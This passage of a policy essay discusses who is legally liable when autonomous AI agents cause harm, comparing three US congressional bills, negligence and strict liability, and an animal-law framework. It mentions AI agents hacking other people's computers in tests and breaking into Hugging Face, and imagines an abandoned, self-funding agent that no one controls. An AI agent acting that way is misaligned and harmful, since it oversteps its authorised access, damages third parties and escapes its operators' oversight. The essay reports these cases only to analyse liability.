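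Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warns that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). His warning is most convincing about criminal law, because a hospital whose records an agent has stolen may still be able to sue the developer for negligence. The hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty.

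Repeated incidents may make intent easier to prove and harm easier to foresee. If a company knows that its agent broke into other people's computers in the last three tests and runs a fourth without changing anything, a jury may well infer that it accepted another break-in. Whether that amounts to intent would depend on what the company knew and how likely a break-in was.

The White House has relied on liability instead of new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that creators "are liable for what they build and generate". In October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. But if existing law makes no one liable for some of the worst incidents, the threat of lawsuits will do little to prevent them.

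### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to close the gap. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026. It would create criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

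*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would amend the hacking law, with separate tests for people who run AI agents and people who develop them. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

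The developer's test depends only on what people knew and did, so a court doesn't have to decide what the agent intended. The operator's test may still raise that question. If "recklessly" describes the agent, a court would have to decide what was going on in the software. The test would be easier to apply if the word described an operator who ignored an obvious risk.

The developer's test also raises a question of fairness, because Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and "should have known" covers people who never realised there was a danger. Criminal law sometimes punishes such carelessness, usually when somebody has died. It seems harsh to imprison an engineer for a break-in she failed to foresee, but reasonable to make her company pay for it.

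Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of her CLAIM Act the following week. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which lawyers call strict liability. In many countries, strict liability already applies to people who keep tigers, who have to pay if one escapes and injures someone, even if the enclosure was well built.

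The AI LEAD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced with the Democratic senator Dick Durbin in autumn 2025, would treat AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, says this would let people bring product liability claims when an AI system harms them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, which opposes the bill, quotes a provision that makes developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, so treating AI as a product doesn't have to mean strict liability. The harms Reason lists include mental anguish, so the bill would suit a family in a case like *Raine v. OpenAI* better than a hospital with stolen records.

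| Proposal | What a claimant would have to prove about the developer | Could a careful developer be liable? | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | It failed to take reasonable precautions and should have known its agent could hack | No | Introduced in the Senate |
| CLAIM Act | Its system caused the harm | Yes | Draft |
| AI LEAD Act | It failed to take reasonable care, at least under one provision | Not under that provision | Introduced in the Senate |

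Congress has not passed any of these bills. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Other senators have been negotiating a broader bill, and a September draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, the override could remove California's ban on the autonomy defence.

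These proposals differ mainly on whether a careful developer should pay for harm. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an AI agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a $100 million break-in, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. Safeguards that cost $1 million would reduce the chance to 2 per cent and prevent $3 million of expected harm, so reasonable care requires them.

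Even with the safeguards, the agent's expected harm is $2 million a year. If developers are liable only for carelessness, a developer that buys the safeguards pays nothing and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability, the developer bears it. Suppose the agent earns the developer $1.5 million a year after the cost of the safeguards. A developer liable only for carelessness would keep selling it. A strictly liable developer would lose $500,000 a year, so it would have to make the agent safer, charge more or withdraw it.

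Withdrawing the agent could still be a mistake. If customers gain $3 million a year from it beyond what they pay, people overall are $2.5 million a year better off with it, even after counting the harm from the break-ins. The developer could raise its price to cover the risk, but it might not be able to charge each customer enough. Strict liability therefore suits dangerous agents better than useful ones that seldom do much damage. Under strict liability, victims also don't have to prove which safeguard a developer should have used, when the developer holds most of the evidence.

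Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a framework by three Harvard researchers, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain. It draws on medieval English law about animals and considers both how dangerous an AI system is and whether it has an owner. A city's chatbot that gives bad business advice is like a Pomeranian, because it does limited harm and has an owner who can pay. A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients is more like a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and changed is like a fox, which nobody owns but most people tolerate. Dangerous systems for which no one can be held accountable are like wolves.

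Farrar treats the agents that broke into Hugging Face as an early version of the wolf. They seem more like an escaped pit bull, since their owner is known. A real wolf might be an agent that someone sets up anonymously on rented computers, with enough money to cover its running costs, and then abandons. The three proposals in Congress would do little for its victims if they could find neither the operator nor a developer with any money. In Britain, motor insurers pay into a fund that compensates people injured by hit-and-run drivers. AI companies could pay into a similar fund.
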